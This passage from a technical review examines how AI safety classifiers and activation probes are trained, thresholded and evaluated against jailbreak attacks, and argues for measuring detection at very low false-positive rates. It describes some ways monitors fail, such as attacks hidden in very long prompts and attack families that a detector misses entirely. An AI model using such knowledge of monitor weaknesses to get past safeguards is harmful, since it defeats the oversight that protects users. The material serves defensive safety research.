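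They compared 14 methods and settings on nine datasets, some from network intrusion detection. The table shows average ranks, where 1 is best.

| Method | Threshold during training | Rank at zero FPR | Rank at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopPush | Highest benign score | 5.5 | 8.3 |
| TopPushK | Mean of the k highest benign scores | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| Grill-NP | Exact 1% quantile of benign scores | 9.6 | 10.2 |
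| Pat&Mat-NP | Smoothed 1% quantile of benign scores | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| TopMean-NP, β = 1% | Mean of the top 1% of benign scores | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| TopMean-NP, β = 3% | Mean of the top 3% of benign scores | 4.6 | 2.9 |

TopPush did much better at its own target than at an FPR of 1%, where Pat&Mat-NP was best. The exact quantile did poorly at both, which Adam and colleagues attribute to its lack of convexity. They recommend TopPushK or TopMean-NP for extremely small FPR limits and the Pat&Mat methods for larger ones. But the smallest nonzero limit they tested was 1%, and they tested only linear scorers.

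TopMean-NP did better at an FPR of 1% when trained with β = 3%, probably because the mean of the top scores is higher than the lowest score in that group. If benign scores thin out exponentially towards the top, about 1.1% of benign items exceed the mean of the top 3%. By the same calculation, a developer aiming for an FPR of 0.1% would use the mean of the top 0.27%.

The Neyman–Pearson objective is the one that matches a fixed limit on the refusal rate. Anthropic's rule of refusing at most 0.1% of WildChat conversations limits a quantile of benign scores, regardless of how many attacks are in the training set. Partial AUC up to a 0.1% false-positive rate is similar, but it also rewards detection at stricter thresholds that the operator may never use.

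The threshold from training is unsuitable for deployment because training lowers the scores of the benign items that determine it. The developer has to set the final threshold on benign exchanges that the classifier hasn't seen. The loss on unseen data is a poor measure of progress, at least for DeepTopPush, because a single new negative can shift the threshold. In ten runs on one image collection, the loss rose on the test data while precision among the highest-scoring images improved.

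## How misuse and harmful-output classifiers are trained, scored and thresholded

Guard models are language models trained to classify prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. Those released for anyone to use include Meta's Llama Guard (2023), the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard (2024), Google's ShieldGemma (2024) and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard (2025). Developers usually compare guard models by F1 or by the area under the precision–recall curve, on benchmarks where harmful items are far more common than in real traffic. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published evaluations of classifiers for their own products that put much more weight on false alarms in ordinary traffic.

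### F1 and the precision–recall curve

F1 combines precision and TPR into one number:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of harmful items the classifier flags, FP the number of benign items it flags, and FN the number of harmful items it misses. The table shows two hypothetical classifiers on a benchmark with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign items.

| | Harmful items flagged | Benign items flagged | TPR | FPR | F1 |
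|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 900 | 50 | 90% | 5% | 0.92 |
| Classifier 2 | 860 | 1 | 86% | 0.1% | 0.92 |

On a service with a million benign exchanges a day, Classifier 1 would wrongly flag 50,000 of them and Classifier 2 only 1,000. The two classifiers have similar F1 scores because, on a balanced benchmark, 50 false flags lower F1 about as much as 40 extra misses.

The precision–recall curve plots precision against TPR (also called recall) at every threshold. The area under it has a similar problem on balanced data. At a TPR of 80%, cutting the FPR from 1% to 0.1% raises precision only from 98.8% to 99.9%. If 1% of the benchmark's items were harmful, the same cut would raise precision from 45% to 89%. The area could therefore be quite informative about low FPRs, but only on a benchmark with a large majority of benign items.

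### The first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described Anthropic's first system of this kind. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category. These are then translated, paraphrased or combined with known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The training data also include a large pool of harmless requests.

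The output classifier estimates at every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. Training minimises the cross-entropy of these estimates plus a next-token prediction loss, which acts as a regulariser. Because a single high score ends the answer, Sharma and colleagues gradually replaced each token's estimate during training with the highest estimate up to that token. Using the highest estimate from the start of training can make it unstable, because only the highest-scoring token then gets a gradient. TopPush similarly lowers the score of only one benign item at a time.

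After training, they tried many combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the one with the highest TPR on a set of jailbreak attempts, subject to three limits:

| Benign data | Limit |
|---|---|
| WildChat, conversations with several turns | 0.5% more refusals than without classifiers |
| WildChat, single requests | 5% FPR |
| OR-Bench, harmless prompts that look harmful | 5% more refusals than without classifiers |

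This is the Neyman–Pearson objective, applied only to the choice of thresholds. The loss during training contained no limit on false positives.

The choice of threshold greatly affected how usable the system was. An early prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break it, and none of the attacks they reported produced sufficiently detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. This is decent evidence that such classifiers can stop determined attackers, but no product could use that operating point. A later version, trained to block chemical-weapons content, refused 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds it hadn't seen in training, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 additional refusals.

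### A loss that concentrates on the highest scores

Labels for whole exchanges cause a problem for a classifier that has to judge an answer while the model is still writing it. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful. Training with a cross-entropy loss at every token then pushes the score towards 50% throughout that harmless paragraph.

Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this in two steps when they trained the linear probes for the successor system, Constitutional Classifiers++. They first averaged the probe's raw output over the last 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger a block. They then weighted the cross-entropy at each position t by

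wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/τ)

where zₜ is the averaged output at position t, the sum runs over all positions in the exchange, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. When τ is very large, all positions count equally. When it is close to zero, only the highest-scoring position counts. They used τ = 1.

For example, suppose an exchange has 100 positions. At one position, z is 2, which corresponds to an 88% probability of harm. At the other 99, z is −4, which corresponds to a probability of about 2%. The loss depends on the true label as follows.

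| True label | Plain average of cross-entropy | Softmax-weighted cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.04 | 1.71 |
| Harmful | 3.98 | 0.89 |

If the exchange is benign, the one confident false alarm gets about 80% of the weight and makes the loss about 40 times the plain average. This is appropriate because that one position would have blocked the answer. If the exchange is harmful, the weighted loss is much smaller than the plain average, because treating the harmless-looking positions as harmless adds little to the loss.

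The weights depend only on how positions within the same exchange score relative to each other. Unlike a pairwise AUC loss, this loss doesn't compare harmful exchanges with benign ones. It gives extra weight to the highest-ranking benign exchanges in the dataset only to the extent that their cross-entropy is larger. But when τ is small, the loss is close to ordinary cross-entropy on an exchange's highest score, which determines whether the system blocks the exchange.

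Cunningham and colleagues tested smoothing and weighting with every threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The probe with neither missed the most attacks. Adding either one helped, and using both worked best. Using both also beat the first system's method, which was to train on the highest estimate so far.

### Comparing classifiers by their misses at 0.1%

The test set for these comparisons was about 7,000 exchanges in which people who had not contributed to the training data tried to get dangerous information out of a model. Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, then counted how many attacks still produced a harmful answer. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best probe. It did better than a small external classifier and nearly as well as a larger one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, although it requires almost no computation. Averaging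 the outputs of the probe and the larger classifier worked better than either alone, probably because they make fairly different mistakes.

This comes close to reporting TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, and is a much better basis for choosing a blocking classifier than AUC. But some attacks that the classifier misses still fail because the model refuses or gives a useless answer, so an attack success rate of 1.4% doesn't mean a TPR of 98.6%. In the earlier study by Sharma and colleagues, only about 14% of a sample of attacks succeeded against the ordinary model without any classifier. Two classifiers reduced this to 0.5%, so they let through about one in 28 of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, rather than one in 200.

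The comparison also depends on using WildChat as the benign data. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers, even though all of them refused 0.1% of WildChat. Classifiers with the same FPR on everyday conversations can therefore differ in how often they flag harmless requests from chemists and biologists.

Cunningham and colleagues used the same attacks to choose the weights for averaging the two outputs and to test the combined classifier, which makes the classifier look slightly better than it should. This probably had little effect, because equal weights worked nearly as well.

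### Refusal rates of 0.38%, 0.073% and 0.05%

From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the final system in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The classifiers scored real traffic, but their flags didn't affect users. The system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports this as an 87% drop from the first published system's 0.38%.

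The new design accounts for less than half of that drop. Cunningham and colleagues also rebuilt the first-generation system, with its separate input and output classifiers, and set its thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The rebuilt system refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and the final system's refusal rate is about a third lower than that. The original 0.38% came from a system with a different constitution and looser limits on false positives.

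| System | Production traffic refused | Computing cost relative to the first row | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 0.073% | 100% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Single exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 28% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Final system | 0.050% | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 |

The final system refused slightly more often than the two before it, though the rates aren't perfectly comparable because the systems guarded different Claude models, whose users may ask different things. The final system's clearest advantage is that it uses less compute.

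A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The final system had the fewest high-risk vulnerabilities per query, but one discovery in 198,000 queries is too few to establish that it is the most robust. At the rebuilt first-generation system's rate, the same number of queries would produce 3.7 discoveries on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Changes to the questions and payments between rounds of testing also make the systems harder to compare.

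Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but in the research paper it is the flag rate, the share of all queries that were flagged. If attacks are very rare, the FPR can't be much higher than 0.05%, but it could be lower, depending on how many of the flagged queries were harmful.

### The Gemini probes and a weighted sum of errors

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained their probes for cyberattack requests with cross-entropy on only about 3,200 examples, roughly 1,200 of them benign. They didn't fix an FPR in advance, and they measured false positives separately on different kinds of benign prompt. For ordinary traffic, the test set contained about 33,000 requests unrelated to cybersecurity. "Hard negatives" were harmless security questions that resemble attack requests, such as how a well-known data breach happened. A third kind combined an ordinary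 coding request with so much code that the average prompt exceeded 900,000 tokens.

The chosen threshold minimised a weighted average of three error rates, with weights of 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on hard negatives. One percentage point of false positives on ordinary traffic therefore counted as much as ten points of missed attacks.

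These weights seem to favour users heavily over security, but they apply to rates rather than numbers of people. In the paper's list of datasets, only short ordinary prompts and short attacks served for choosing the threshold, so the rule amounts to minimising

10 × FPR + (1 − TPR)

If one request in 10,000 is an attack and the operator considers a miss about 1,000 times as bad as a false flag, the formula in Flach's account of operating points puts the best threshold where the slope of the ROC curve drops to 10. This rule guarantees only that the false-positive rate is at most 10% on the data used to choose the threshold.

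The table shows results for five probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose language model prompted to act as a classifier. AlphaEvolve designed one of the probes. It is a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best.

| Classifier | FPR, ordinary short prompts | FPR, short hard negatives | FPR, ordinary long prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks |
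|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| AlphaEvolve's probe | 0.1% | 5.4% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% |
| Rolling attention probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Plain attention probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 1.05% | 11.4% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 1.1% | 6.0% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0% |

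A single FPR describes none of these classifiers well. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flags 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but 14% of short hard negatives. The differences are even larger on long prompts, because the probes in this table were trained only on short ones. The linear probe averages over all tokens, so an attack hidden in a huge amount of code barely changes its score. The MultiMax probe sums the highest token score from each of its 20 components. A prompt with hundreds of thousands of tokens is much more likely to produce a high score by accident, and the probe flags 82% of harmless prompts of that length. The rolling attention probe takes the highest average over any window of ten tokens, which avoids both problems fairly well. Kramár and colleagues selected it for their further experiments.

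The figures for misses also depend strongly on the weights. When Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5, the rolling attention probe's FPR on ordinary short prompts fell from 0.7% to 0.2%, but the share of short attacks it missed rose from 9% to 17%. That FPR was still about twice the 0.1% that Anthropic uses for WildChat. They had also tried hard limits on the FPR but found the results confusing, because the score can jump when a classifier goes just over the limit. A weighted sum changes more smoothly, but it can give a good score to a classifier whose FPR is too high for users if the classifier detects enough additional attacks.

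The same researchers did report AUC for separate experiments on public datasets, which covered topics such as ethics and news. The plain attention probe practically tied with the AlphaEvolve designs for the highest median AUC, at about 0.975, compared with 0.944 for logistic regression. These scores gave no indication that the plain attention probe would miss 88% of long attacks. The same would have been true of any measure computed on short texts, not only AUC.

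### Cascades and the middle of the ROC curve

The first stage of a cascade can run at a far higher FPR than a classifier that blocks. Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold of their two-stage system so that it flagged the vast majority of known attacks. They chose the second threshold separately, so that the second classifier alone would flag 0.1% of WildChat. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage. In the final system, where a probe does the first check, 5.5% did.

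In a two-stage cascade, an attack that the first classifier misses never reaches the second, so the cascade's TPR can't exceed the first stage's. If the first stage catches 80% of attacks, the cascade can catch at most 80%. The first classifier's ROC curve therefore needs to reach a TPR close to 100% at an FPR low enough that the operator can check everything flagged. The second classifier needs the highest possible TPR at a very low FPR.

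What the operator can afford follows from simple arithmetic. In the two-stage system, the first classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second. With every exchange going through the first stage and 10% through the second, the total was

1/3 + 0.10 = 0.43

of the cost of running the second classifier on everything. The first stage accounted for about 77% of that total. A probe costs almost nothing, so in the final system only the 5.5% of escalated traffic matters, and the total falls to about 0.055. This is close to an eighth of 0.43 and matches the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. By the same calculation, a probe could escalate 40% of all traffic and still cost slightly less than the earlier two-stage system. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on how many additional attacks it would catch.

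AUC is much more useful for choosing a first stage than for choosing a classifier that blocks. By the earlier lower bound, an AUC of 0.99 guarantees a TPR of 82% at an FPR of 5.5% and 90% at an FPR of 10%. An AUC of 0.999 guarantees 98% and 99% at the same FPRs. Most of the area still lies at FPRs too high even for a first stage, so partial AUC up to an FPR of 5% or 10%, the range used in several experiments described earlier, is a better fit. Two-way partial AUC may be better still, because it concentrates on the harmful items with the lowest scores, which a first stage is most likely to miss.

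In Anthropic's final system, the probe also helps set the final score for escalated exchanges, which is 0.55 times the probe's raw output plus 0.45 times the external classifier's. It therefore has to separate attacks from benign exchanges even within the most suspicious 5.5% of traffic. A probe chosen only for its TPR at an FPR of 5.5% could rank the exchanges in that group badly, which would make the final decisions less accurate.

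Kramár and colleagues optimised the two thresholds of their cascade together. Their method starts by sending every prompt to the large language model, then gradually moves prompts to the probe, which labels the lowest-scoring ones benign and the highest-scoring ones attacks. Each step moves prompts from whichever end adds the least error per language-model call saved. Some steps reduce the error, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong. The best cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash sent about 8% of prompts to the language model and had a lower measured error than either classifier alone. They also report that a cascade can have a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The uncertainty intervals are wide, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

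According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI has used a different kind of first stage, a fast classifier that checks only whether a conversation is about a sensitive subject such as biology. A second classifier, which takes more compute, then looks for actual danger. A student's question about cell division should therefore pass to the second stage. As a detector of harmful requests, the topic filter could have a high FPR even if it never misjudged a topic.

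### What companies report about finished systems

Announcements of new models often report only one side of the trade-off between TPR and FPR. Nerdschalk's *OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini Models Achieve 98.7% Success Rate* reports that OpenAI's monitor for biological and chemical threats blocked 98.7% of risky prompts in tests of these 2025 models. That is a TPR, which doesn't define an operating point without an FPR, since a monitor that blocked every prompt would score 100%. Anthropic's figure of over 99% for its new Fable 5 cybersecurity classifier has the same limitation. The 85% cut in biology fallbacks is a relative change in flags, which isn't enough to calculate either error rate.

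In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. This is a stronger kind of claim because reducing both errors is an improvement however one weighs them, at least for the requests in the test. But it describes the model's behaviour, which could improve without any change to a separate classifier.

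Outside tests can show how much the model's own refusals and the classifiers each contribute. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of the model with and without OpenAI's biological classifiers. An early version without the classifiers rarely refused requests in a benchmark about evading screening, while every version with full safeguards refused them all. OpenAI then supplied an updated model that refused them all even without classifiers. Testing only the complete product would have given the same result before and after this change. A benchmark of harmful requests also can't measure the classifiers' false positives.

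The research papers on Constitutional Classifiers++ and the Gemini probes are more informative because they report misses together with either false positives or a flag rate, so a reader can place their classifiers at least roughly on an ROC curve.

### Why these developers train with cross-entropy

All three research papers follow roughly the same steps. The developers train the classifier with some form of cross-entropy, set its threshold on benign data and then count the attacks it misses. None of their main systems uses a pairwise AUC, partial-AUC or top-of-list loss. The developers address the need for a very low FPR mostly after training, when they set the threshold and choose among finished classifiers.

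Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest weighted error on their validation data. AlphaEvolve generated about 2,500 designs and compared them by a similar weighted error, in which a false positive on ordinary traffic counted 50 times as much as a miss. Each probe still trained with cross-entropy, but the search selected for designs that produced few false positives when trained this way. The choice of design affected the error more than the choice of starting point did. The best design had a typical error of 0.025, compared with 0.064 for the linear probe, while choosing the best starting point lowered the error by only 0.008 on average.

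Training with cross-entropy makes practical sense because its ideal scorer is also the ideal scorer at every FPR, so a large model with plenty of suitable data should have less need than a simple one for a loss that targets low FPRs. Such losses also require many benign examples. With the 1,200 benign examples used for the Gemini probes, an FPR of 0.1% allows only one false positive, so a partial-AUC loss with that limit would be nearly the same as TopPush and just as sensitive to wrong labels. With cross-entropy, developers can also change the acceptable FPR later by moving the threshold, without retraining.

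A different loss seems most likely to help linear probes, because they often can't represent the ideal scorer. The gain from softmax weighting shows that the choice of loss matters for them even when the share of WildChat flagged is fixed at 0.1%. But Cunningham and colleagues tested only variants of cross-entropy on single exchanges, so it is unclear whether a partial-AUC or Neyman–Pearson loss would have caught more attacks.

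## Studies that report both AUC and detection at a fixed false-positive rate

Several academic studies from 2025 and 2026 report both AUC and detection at a fixed false-positive rate for the same classifiers and test data. Cunningham and colleagues compared their classifiers at a fixed flag rate but didn't publish AUCs, so we can't tell from their results whether the best classifier would also have had the highest AUC.

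### Three ways to find a harmful-intent direction

In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) built linear probes for 12 small language models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters and used 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts to compare several ways of choosing the direction along which a probe measures activations. The test set had 670 harmful prompts and 750 benign ones, of which 500 were everyday instructions from Alpaca and 250 were harmless prompts from XSTest that look harmful. An FPR of 1% allows at most seven false positives among the 750 benign prompts.

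The simplest method uses the direction from the average benign activation to the average harmful one. The second starts with that direction and adjusts it to maximise a smoothed AUC, the average of 1/(1 + e^(−t)) over all pairs of harmful and benign prompts, where t is the harmful score minus the benign score. This curve is flat at both ends, so pairs in which the harmful prompt scores far below the benign one have almost no effect on the adjustment. The third method maximises the same smoothed AUC but scores a prompt by the angle between its activations and the direction.

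| Method | Mean AUC | Mean TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed AUC | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Difference of averages | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Smoothed AUC on angles | 0.962 | 60.7% |

Both measures rank the methods in the same order. Llorente-Saguer stresses that the first two methods differ by only 0.007 in AUC but by 9 percentage points in TPR, more than ten times as much. Ordinary score distributions would produce roughly the same gap, so it isn't a sign of anything unusual at the top of the ranking. In the earlier model with normal distributions of equal spread, AUCs of 0.975 and 0.982 correspond to TPRs of 67% and 74% at an FPR of 1%.

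In two of the 12 models, the angle method had the highest AUC of the three methods and the lowest TPR. Its lead in AUC was 0.001 each time, and choosing it for that lead would have lost 2.5 points of TPR in one model and 4.8 in the other. When both scorers are poor, the one with the lower TPR can lead by more in AUC. In one model, an angle score that used no harmful examples had an AUC of 0.758 and caught 0.3% of harmful prompts, while a random direction had an AUC of 0.694 and caught 2.7%.

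The results support training on AUC. The smoothed-AUC direction had the highest TPR at a 1% FPR in 11 of the 12 models and tied for the highest in the other, even though its objective gives no special weight to low FPRs. But the main alternative was a simple difference of averages, and the study didn't test cross-entropy or partial AUC. With 100 benign training prompts, a partial AUC up to a 1% FPR would have depended on a single benign prompt at a time.

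### The same test with guard models

Llorente-Saguer also ran three guard models and Latent Guard, a probe published by Zhao and colleagues in 2025, on the same prompts.

| Classifier | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7 billion parameters | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| Smoothed-AUC probe, mean of 12 models | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 57.6% |
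| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 0.939 | 30.4% |

ShieldGemma is the study's main example of a classifier with a fairly high AUC that detects poorly at a low FPR. Its AUC is 0.94, but it misses seven in ten harmful prompts at an FPR of 1%. It still ranks last by both AUC and TPR, so the two measures agree on its position.

The choice of benign prompts mattered much more than the choice of measure. The next table uses harmful prompts only from HarmBench, a public collection, and compares them with each kind of benign prompt separately.

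| Classifier | AUC, everyday prompts | TPR, everyday prompts | AUC, harmless look-alikes | TPR, harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 0.990 | 84.5% | 0.816 | 30.5% |
| Smoothed-AUC probe | 0.961 | 59.6% | 0.973 | 76.9% |

ShieldGemma outperforms the probe on everyday prompts but does worse on look-alikes, whether measured by AUC or by TPR at 1% FPR. A developer who tested only on everyday prompts would therefore have missed its weakness on look-alikes with either measure.

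### Reusing a probe after the model changes

A developer might fit a probe to a base model and keep using it after training the model to follow instructions. Llorente-Saguer tested this with the difference of averages. In three of the four model families, the old direction's AUC on the instruction-tuned model was at most 0.010 below that of a newly fitted direction. In the fourth, Google's Gemma-3, the old direction had an AUC of 0.922, compared with 0.979 for the new one, and a TPR of 17.5% at an FPR of 1%, compared with 75.1%.

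The old probe had lost more than three quarters of its detections, though its AUC was still 0.922. If scores were normally distributed with equal spread, that AUC would correspond to a TPR of 37%, so the loss was concentrated at low FPRs. On a version of Gemma-3 altered to stop it refusing, the old direction had an AUC of 0.900 and a TPR of only 10%. AUC fell in both cases, so someone tracking only AUC would have noticed a problem but not how serious it was.

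In one of these transfers, to a Llama model altered in the same way, the base model's direction had a lower AUC than the altered model's own direction (0.981 against 0.988) but caught more harmful prompts (73.3% against 70.1%).

### A prompted model that overtakes the probes

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tried to detect conversations in which a mistake could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice, so the positives are not necessarily misuse. They trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, using about 8,000 synthetic examples. They compared the probes with Llama and Gemma models of various sizes that were either fine-tuned or prompted for the task.

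The six test sets came from other sources and contained 6,461 items in total, half of them benign. The largest set had 1,492 benign items and the smallest had 43, too few for an FPR of 1% to allow any false positives. Results are averages over the six sets.

McKenzie and colleagues found that at an FPR of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. The probe's mean AUC was 0.916, close to the 0.929 of a prompted 70-billion-parameter model. They concluded that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone where false positives directly affect users. They recommended using the probes as a first stage, for which they considered FPRs of 20% to 40% acceptable.

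The comparison with a smaller prompted model, Llama-3.1-8B, produced a real reversal. It had a mean AUC of 0.877, clearly below the probe's, but a higher TPR than the probes at an FPR of 1%. An operator choosing a blocking classifier by AUC would have picked the wrong one. (Another table in the paper gives the prompted 8B model an AUC of 0.916, which would make it a tie. That table also gives the 70B model a much higher AUC than the rest of the paper, so it probably comes from a different evaluation.)

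One possible reason is that individual words can mislead the probes. One probe classified a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but no longer did so when McKenzie and colleagues removed the word "emergency". A few such errors can use up the whole allowance of false positives, and a prompted model may be better at recognising that these messages are harmless. The selection process may also have contributed, because the researchers chose both their main probe design and the wording of the prompts by average AUC on development data.

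On the largest test set, of conversations between people and an AI assistant, the probes also had better ROC curves overall than the fine-tuned models. At low FPRs this advantage disappeared, and both were far behind the best prompted model. So AUC can also show a difference between classifiers that doesn't exist at the threshold where they would run.

### What a monitor adds to the model's own refusals

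Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, judged monitors against the model's own refusals, which already act as a classifier with one operating point. For each of 15 models, they set every monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many benign prompts as the model refused, then compared how many harmful prompts the monitor flagged with how many the model refused.

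The main test set contained 1,712 harmful prompts, reworded with slang, persuasive arguments or jailbreak techniques, and 536 benign ones. Some of the benign prompts had the same jailbreak-style wrapping, and the others were everyday instructions with a violent-sounding word or two added. The models refused a median of 4.5% of the benign prompts, or about 24, so this comparison is at an FPR much higher than 1%.

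The table gives medians over the 15 models. Some monitors read the activations at the end of the user's prompt, and one reads them just before the model starts its reply. Embeddings are lists of numbers that a separate small model produces to represent a text's meaning.

| Classifier | AUC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.811 | 39.5% |
| Small neural network on embeddings | 0.811 | 34.9% |
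| Small neural network on activations, end of prompt | 0.809 | 36.0% |
| Linear probe, end of prompt | 0.809 | 31.5% |
| Logistic regression on embeddings | 0.794 | 32.7% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 0.779 | 43.9% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Latent Guard variant, end of prompt | 0.70 | 30.1% |
| Latent Guard, end of prompt | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| The model's own refusals | – | 32.1% |

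Latent Guard applied just before the reply catches more harmful prompts than any other classifier in the table, although five others have a higher AUC. The Latent Guard variant also catches more than the word-frequency classifier, although the variant has a lower AUC. These reversals are larger than those among the harmful-intent directions.

A good AUC is also weak evidence that a monitor improves on the model's refusals. The linear probe, with an AUC of 0.809, separates harmful prompts from harmless ones fairly well, but it catches no more harmful prompts than the model already refuses. It might catch different ones, but an operator who blocked every prompt that either the probe flagged or the model refused would also get the false alarms of both.

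Latent Guard, applied just before the reply, beats the refusals in 12 of the 15 models, by a median of 7.4 points. By that position, however, whether the model will refuse is largely settled, and Mishra and colleagues show that the score follows this outcome. When one model refused a prompt and another did not, each model's score tended to match its own behaviour. Of the study's 38 activation-based monitors, every one that clearly beat the refusals was tied to the model's refusal behaviour in this way.

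Part of the gain is also an artefact of how the study counted refusals. It searched replies for stock phrases, so it missed refusals that were worded differently. In a check of 135 replies to harmful prompts that the study had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. The monitor with the most detections is therefore a poor safeguard against requests that the model would fully comply with. Llama Guard 3, which doesn't use the monitored model's activations, did better than the model's own refusals for nine models and worse for two.

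On held-out prompts without rewording, all the activation monitors had an AUC of at least 0.998, so by the earlier lower bound their TPR was at least 80% at an FPR of 1%. Neither measure on these prompts would have predicted the poor results on reworded prompts. The linear probe caught a median of 47 percentage points more than the refusals when the threshold was set only on the benign violent-sounding instructions, but 8 points fewer when it was set only on the benign jailbreak-style prompts.

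### Averages that hide one kind of attack

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four jailbreak detectors that use a model's internal signals. They used four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 12 families of attack, such as persuasive rewriting, translation into Zulu and strings of nonsense characters. The benign test data were 500 prompts from WildChat and 500 from ToxicChat, another collection of real users' messages, and the FPR limits were 5% and 1%. Even with thresholds set on real users' prompts, some detectors had a high AUC but a low TPR for the same attack family.

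An AUC for all attacks together can hide such a failure almost completely. Suppose a detector is tested on 12 equally common families of attack. It ranks 11 of them above every benign prompt, but ranks the twelfth below the top 5% of benign prompts and above the rest. Its AUC is 0.996. At an FPR of 1%, it catches 92% of all attacks but none from the twelfth family, and an attacker who discovers this will use only that family. The overall TPR can hide the failure too, because it depends on how common each attack is in the test set. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore recommend reporting TPR separately for each family at a low FPR, with AUC as a supplement.

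They also found that changing a detector's reference examples to catch more attacks from one family can reduce detection of others. A developer who checks only the average could easily miss this.

### When reasoning raises accuracy and lowers detection

Accuracy, like AUC, can rise while detection at a low false-positive rate falls. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as a safety classifier and compared its verdicts with and without written reasoning. Reasoning raised average accuracy over nine test sets but lowered average TPR at an FPR of 1% from 40.0% to 13.8%.

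On XSTest, the reasoning classifier caught 97.4% of harmful items at its default threshold, with a false-positive rate (FPR) of 17.9%. At an FPR of 3% it caught 1.3%, and at 1% it caught none. The study attributes this to overconfidence. In one example, the classifier initially gave a harmless prompt a 9% probability of being unsafe, then raised it to 99% as it reasoned.

Only the order of the scores matters, so extreme scores are harmless by themselves. Detection at a low false-positive rate (FPR) suffers when many benign items get the same near-certain scores as the harmful ones, because no threshold can separate them. The classifier's mistakes had more moderate scores when it ran without reasoning. Combining the scores from both modes largely preserved the accuracy of the reasoning mode and the low-FPR detection of the non-reasoning mode.

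In this result, reasoning catches more at high FPRs and less at low ones, so the two modes' ROC curves cross. When curves cross, choosing by AUC can lead to the wrong classifier, though the result doesn't establish that AUC would also have favoured reasoning.

### How often the order changes

Two of these studies report enough figures to count the reversals. The table covers every pair of classifiers in three sets of results. In the second set, the five classifiers from the comparison with guard models are tested on six combinations of harmful and benign data.

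| Results | Pairs | Same order | Equal AUC | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llorente-Saguer, three directions in each of 12 models | 36 | 29 | 3 | 4 |
| Llorente-Saguer, guard models and probes | 60 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Mishra and colleagues, nine classifiers | 36 | 25 | 2 | 9 |

In about one in ten pairs of classifiers with different AUCs, the classifier with the higher AUC detects less at the fixed false-positive rate. This figure is rough, because the same classifiers appear in many pairs and some differences are well within the margin of error. It leaves out the reversal found by McKenzie and colleagues, who published most of their results as graphs.

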